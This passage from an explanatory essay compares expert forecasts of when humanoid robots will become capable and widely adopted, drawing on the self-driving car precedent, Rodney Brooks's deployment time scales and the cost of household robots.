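| Huang | January 2026 | Human-level ability | 2026 | Hands, motors and touch |
| Playter | January 2026 | Robots in factories, then in homes | 2028–2030, then 2033–2035 | Starting with controlled places |
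| Yao | July 2026 | Common tasks out of the box, 70–80% success | 2028 | About 100 million hours of data |
| Five other panellists | July 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | 2029–2031 | Varies: data, recovery, simulation, hardware |
| Wang Xiaogang | August 2026 | "ChatGPT moment", then broad commercial use | 2027, then 2031–2032 | World models and data from workers |
| Wang Xingxing | August 2026 | Dramatic breakthrough in robot "brains" | 2028–2029 at the earliest | High-quality real data |
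| Candelon and Asséo | November 2026 | Assembly lines, then shops, then homes | By 2029, by 2031, 2036–2041 | Better models, real data, cheaper computing |
| Brooks | September 2025 | Humanoids that can take over any manual job | Not within decades | Touch, and a way to record it |
| Brooks | January 2026 | Deployed hands that compare well with human ones | After 2036 | The same |

None of these rows gives a date for the economy-wide threshold. Wang Xiaogang's "broad commercial use" comes closest, but robots could be used in many industries and still do only a small share of the work.

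### Why AGI dates are not robot dates

Larger forecasting exercises tend to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Whether an AGI date is also the date when robots become capable depends on the definition of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

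That definition leaves out cooks, plumbers and warehouse workers. AI could meet it even if no robot could empty a dishwasher. Robots could also do much paid work long before AI outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and scientists in everything they do. So these experts could consistently expect useful robots either before or after 2050.

In July 2026, about 1,900 users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively predicted that the "first general AI system" would appear in October 2032. To qualify, a system must meet several conditions, including passing a robotic assembly test. Passing that test by any given date is at least as likely as meeting all the conditions, so the forecast implies at least a 50% chance that a robot will be able to pass it by October 2032.

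This is information about robots, but only about how well they do assembly. Assembly is hard for them, since assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture was one of the two tasks on which Rivière and Denain found robots furthest behind. But a robot that can assemble something in a test may still be too slow, fragile or expensive to use.

The two results also can't show how much time the physical requirement adds. Adding a robot test should make a forecast date later, yet the Metaculus date, which includes one, is about 15 years earlier than the Institute's. The difference must come from the other conditions or from who answered. Measuring the delay for robots would require asking the same people for both dates, such as when AI will do most office work and when it will do most manual work.

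Even if a forecast got the date of AGI right, the robots would still have to be manufactured. Building 100 million humanoids would take several years after robots became good enough to cause a surge in demand.

### The record of earlier forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the eighth review, he concludes that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He judges his own predictions, which is a weakness, but he has left their original wording unchanged so that others can check them.

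Self-driving cars are the most useful precedent because they are robots that had to cope with unpredictable surroundings. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, gives a timeline from his own experience:

- In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich.
- In 2007 a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, persuaded many people that such cars could be practical.
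- In 2012 he rode on a highway in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis.
- In 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

It therefore took 39 years to get from an early demonstration to a fleet of that size, and 14 years from a ride in which the technology must have seemed nearly finished. By then, General Motors had closed Cruise, once the leading robotaxi service.

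These cars also depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered over 7,000 traffic lights that were out. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, and they sent so many requests that waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

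Forecasts are hard to score when the meaning of their terms changes. In 2018, "self-driving car" meant a car that would take its owner anywhere without human help. Now it usually means a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and staff who can advise it remotely. A forecast of self-driving cars for the mid-2020s was therefore correct only under the newer meaning. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change in the same way, to include machines with wheels, three arms or simple grippers. A bet on humanoids in 2035 would be worth making only if it defined the term carefully.

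Brooks's own slides from 1998 made much the same case for humanoids that companies make today. Some of those companies are now trying to lower expectations. Brooks cites a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which the head of Weave, which makes laundry robots, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. A robot seller's warning is better evidence than a robot seller's promise because it goes against the seller's commercial interest.

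Sceptics have been wrong too, mostly by underestimating what robots could do in demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, completed most of the household challenges that Brooks had cited. Brooks also admits that he didn't foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its launches. Its Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. That is growth of 38% a year, which he calls a very high sustained rate for any complex technology. Optimists have tended to underestimate how long wide use takes, but Falcon 9 shows that sceptics can overestimate it.

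### From a working demonstration to wide use

Brooks divides the development of a technology into stages that move at very different speeds. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. Hype spreads much faster, and he thinks people mistakenly expect everything else to happen as quickly.

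Brooks's examples include Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. *Deployment at scale takes decades* adds a case from his own research. He contributed 40 years ago to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, and it took 30 years to start becoming practical.

Applying his delay to Wang Xiaogang's forecast suggests that a mistake about adoption could matter more than a ten-year mistake about the science. If the breakthrough comes in 2027, as Wang forecasts, but adoption takes another 20 years, broad commercial use arrives in 2047. If the breakthrough comes ten years late but adoption is as quick as Wang expects, broad commercial use arrives in 2041 or 2042.

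A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different, and that they were wrong in all his examples. That is a reasonable warning, but he chose the examples himself, and domesticated animals and sailing ships are weak evidence about a machine that a factory can rent. A fairer test would use machines that did an existing job for less money and fitted into existing buildings. The Falcon 9 shows that the use of hardware can grow quickly once it works and has a customer, though SpaceX itself was the customer for about half the launches.

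At the Falcon 9's growth rate of 38% a year, annual humanoid production would take about 13 years to rise from 16,000 in 2025 to a million. Some robot makers promise much faster growth. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than twice as many as the world would make from 2028 to 2030 in the production scenario described earlier.

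Talla lists five conditions for selling millions of robots: they must be accurate on varied tasks, reliable when repeating them, safe, and affordable, and people must be willing to have them around. All five are necessary. If each independently had an 80% chance of being met by 2035, the chance of meeting all five would be 33% (0.8⁵).

Such conditions take time to meet even when the robot can do the job, and safety is an example. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed it. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that used the unpowered motors as brakes, but nobody has found an equivalent for legs. In the comments under Brooks's 2025 essay, someone writing for the humanoid maker Agility called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that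 could safely work beside people in industry, but Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of these disagreements are about prerequisites. Brooks thinks robots need touch and a way to record it, while Yao thinks they mainly need more data. If robots with simple grippers and cameras reach 80% success on new household tasks by 2028, Brooks will have been wrong about what such tasks require. Huang and Talla also disagree about prerequisites, since one emphasises the hand and the other the brain. LeCun's best case is five years just to find a convincing path to human-level intelligence. That is later than most of the Shanghai panel's dates for robots, though he was describing a much higher standard.

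Other disagreements disappear once the threshold is clear. Brooks writes that robots' dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still look pathetic beside a human hand, and he expects many specialised robots to succeed. Candelon and Asséo expect robots to spread task by task. Both forecasts could come true, because robots could work in most factories and shops without being able to button a shirt reliably. Brooks's forecast is hard to score because he doesn't say how dexterous a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong.

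Forecasts for factories and homes differ because of cost. A factory can use a robot for 20 hours a day, but a household may have only an hour of work for it. 1X charges $499 a month for its home robot, which comes to about $16 per useful hour if the robot works one hour a day and about $4 if it works four. Better software that lets the same robot do twice as many chores therefore makes it worth much more to a family.

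Wang Xiaogang and Brooks disagree most about the speed of adoption, and evidence should arrive soon. ACE plans to put robots in at least 1,000 stores by August 2027 and 10,000 by August 2028. If the robots work with little human help and the store owners keep paying for them, Brooks's 20-year forecast will look too long. If the robots depend on remote operators, 1,000 stores would be much weaker evidence against it, as Waymo's experience suggests.
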